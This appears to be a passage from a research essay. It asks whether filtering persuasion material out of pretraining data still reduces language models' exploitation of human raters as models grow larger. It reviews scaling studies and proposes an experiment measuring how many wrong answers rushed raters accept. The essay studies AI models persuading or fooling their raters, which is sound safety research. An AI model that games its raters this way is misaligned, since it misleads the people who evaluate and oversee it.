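Researchers have already found filters that helped small models but were too strict for larger ones. In the BETR experiments, they compared keeping the best 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a collection of web text. According to their fitted curves, keeping 3% was best at 10^20 FLOP, 10% at around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. They summarize the trend as

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

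where F is the percentage of text to keep and C is the training compute in FLOP. If the formula continued to hold, F would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. The researchers don't claim that it holds that far, and they say a different curve might fit better as F approaches 100%. When they kept the model size the same and only trained for longer, the best percentage changed much more slowly. The number of parameters therefore seems to matter, as well as total compute.

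Mohri and colleagues found that raw web text eventually beat filtered versions in all but their smaller models. They also tested adding two kinds of junk to the raw text, random strings of letters and extra web pages with the words in random order. Both made the smallest model worse. But a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough did better with most of the mixtures containing scrambled pages than with the raw text alone. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "Paris" near "France", and a large enough model can evidently make use of that.

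One simple mathematical model of why size helps treats each kind of text as a separate task. In this model, a network with too little capacity has to sacrifice some tasks to do well on others, while one with enough capacity can learn them all without interference.

The more text there is, the more training it takes before raw text outperforms filtered text, so for the web as a whole that point is still far away. A model with 1 billion parameters reached it after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating from such results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that on a 240-trillion-token web collection, raw text would outperform text from one standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. A filter that will eventually make models worse could therefore still be the right choice for years.

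These results suggest that a persuasion filter would do more harm to larger models, because a large model can learn useful things from text that a small one can do without. A threshold that does no noticeable harm to a model with 1 billion parameters may be too strict for one with 100 billion. The results don't show that the filter's benefit would disappear in larger models, because the filters tested select for quality and aren't meant to remove an ability. The scrambled pages also suggest that large models might learn about persuasion from fragments that no classifier would flag.

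A trend can also change direction. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. When researchers at Google tried the tasks on models up to the size of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, performance on several of them recovered, giving a U-shaped curve. One explanation is that medium-sized models learn to follow a misleading clue that small ones miss, and only the largest learn to ignore it. Extending the original trend would have wrongly predicted that performance would keep falling. With filtering, the change of direction could come at a much smaller model size. In the translation experiment by Briakou and colleagues, the effect of removing translations into and out of the major European languages had already shrunk by 8 billion parameters.

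### How often small experiments get it right

On simpler questions, small experiments often predict what happens in larger models. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 different corpora. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the largest. Results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On some tests, including general knowledge and science questions, predictions were as accurate with 0.01% of the largest model's compute, as long as the researchers measured probabilities instead of counting correct answers.

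It therefore makes sense to use small models to reject filters that do obvious damage. But the 150-million-parameter model in the study by Magnusson and colleagues used about a forty-fourth of the largest model's compute. Even the most impressive result covers a 10,000-fold gap in compute, not a million-fold one. Some abilities were also much harder to predict than others. SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, was one of the hardest at every size, and it is probably the closest of the ten tests to persuasion. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated their largest runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora. A weak persuasion filter might have a smaller effect than that.

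The more serious limitation is that these experiments predict which corpus is better, but not by how much. In all four shapes set out at the beginning, the filtered model exploits its raters less than the unfiltered one at every size. A small experiment could therefore identify the better corpus every time without showing whether the benefit will rise from 2 points to 12 or fall from 10 to 2 as models get larger.

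In principle, researchers could find out by fitting a curve to results from several model sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing this, and none picked the better corpus more reliably than a test at one size that used the same amount of compute. This may be partly because they trained all their models on 100 tokens per parameter. When the amount of text always grows in proportion to the model, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the improvement, a problem Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

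The difficulty is easiest to see in a common formula for loss,

L = L_min + u/N^α + v/D^β,

where L_min is the loss that would remain however large the model and corpus were. The exponents α and β are usually close to each other. Suppose both are 0.3 and every model gets 20 tokens per parameter. The results then determine only the combination u + 0.41v. Setting both u and v to 1 fits the data exactly as well as setting u to 0.5 and v to 2.23. But for a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter, the second pair predicts about a fifth less excess loss than the first.

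Kricheli and colleagues tested this with models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. Fits based on varied combinations of model size and amount of training text predicted the loss of other models better than fits based on a fixed ratio of the two in 97.3% of comparisons. The models were tiny, and the study measured only pretraining loss. But Rathi and Radford also kept the ratio roughly constant, so their results can't show how much of the growing slowdown came from additional parameters and how much from additional text. This matters because developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

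### An experiment that could distinguish the four shapes

A suitable experiment might use models with 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At the two smaller sizes, the researchers would also train models on 10 and 200 tokens per parameter. This spread is just wide enough to pass the test that Kricheli and colleagues propose for separating the effects of model size and text. At each size, the researchers would compare five corpora:

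- the full corpus
- a narrowly filtered one, without manuals, textbooks and guides on persuasion
- a broadly filtered one, which also leaves out advertising, editorials and fiction about deception
- two controls, with as much text removed at random as each filter removes

The filtered models would train on slightly less text than the baseline, and the controls would show how much difference that makes by itself. The controls can't show whether a filter reduces exploitation only by making the model write badly, so the researchers would also have to test each model's accuracy, writing and ordinary conversation. They would tune the learning rate for each corpus and train every model at least twice with different random seeds.

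All the models would then go through the same supervised fine-tuning and the same training on ratings, with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before and after the training on ratings, hurried raters would judge the models' answers to questions with known correct answers, and the researchers would count how many wrong answers the raters accepted.

If every model answered the same questions, raters might accept more of the large models' wrong answers just because the questions those models got wrong were harder to check. To control for this, the researchers could include questions at several levels of difficulty and compare the filtered and unfiltered models within each level. They should also report accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers, since larger models are wrong less often.

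Showing that a benefit has changed takes more judgments than showing that it exists, because the result depends on four measured rates instead of two. If raters accept around 30% of wrong answers, reliably showing that the benefit had fallen from 6 points to 1 would take about 2,600 wrong answers from each of the four models. Rating them would be a lot of human work, but a large company could afford the computing. Training two models on each corpus at the four main sizes would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 0.3% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

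Before training the 30-billion-parameter models, the researchers would use the results from the three smaller sizes to publish a forecast of the benefit of filtering at 30 billion, with a range of uncertainty. Otherwise they could too easily choose a curve afterwards that happened to fit all four sizes. A correct forecast would give some reason to trust the same curve for slightly larger models.

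The table gives an invented example of each shape and the explanation it would favor.

| Shape | Benefit in points at 0.5, 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 1 / 3 / 6 / 10 | Larger models rely more on persuasion text, as they seem to on medical text |
| Flat | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | The filter removes a few techniques and leaves the rest of the model's persuasive ability intact |
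| Shrinking | 9 / 6 / 3 / 1 | Larger models learn the same strategies from other text or from ratings |
| Rising, then falling | 1 / 5 / 6 / 2 | Small models rarely exploit raters, and large ones manage it without the filtered text |

If the benefit shrank in larger models, comparing the two filters would help to explain why. If only the narrow filter stopped working, the models were most likely learning from examples of persuasion that it had left in. If neither filter worked, the tests done before the training on ratings would help to narrow down the cause. A benefit that was there before this training and gone afterwards would suggest that the ratings had restored the ability to persuade. If the benefit was already missing, the models had probably learned to persuade from ordinary text or from the fine-tuning data.

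If the filters had no effect at the two smallest sizes, that would be uninformative unless the unfiltered models at those sizes were already exploiting their raters. A benefit that was still rising at 30 billion parameters could also fall at larger scales, and training Grok 4 took over 4,000 times as much compute as training a model of that size would in this experiment.
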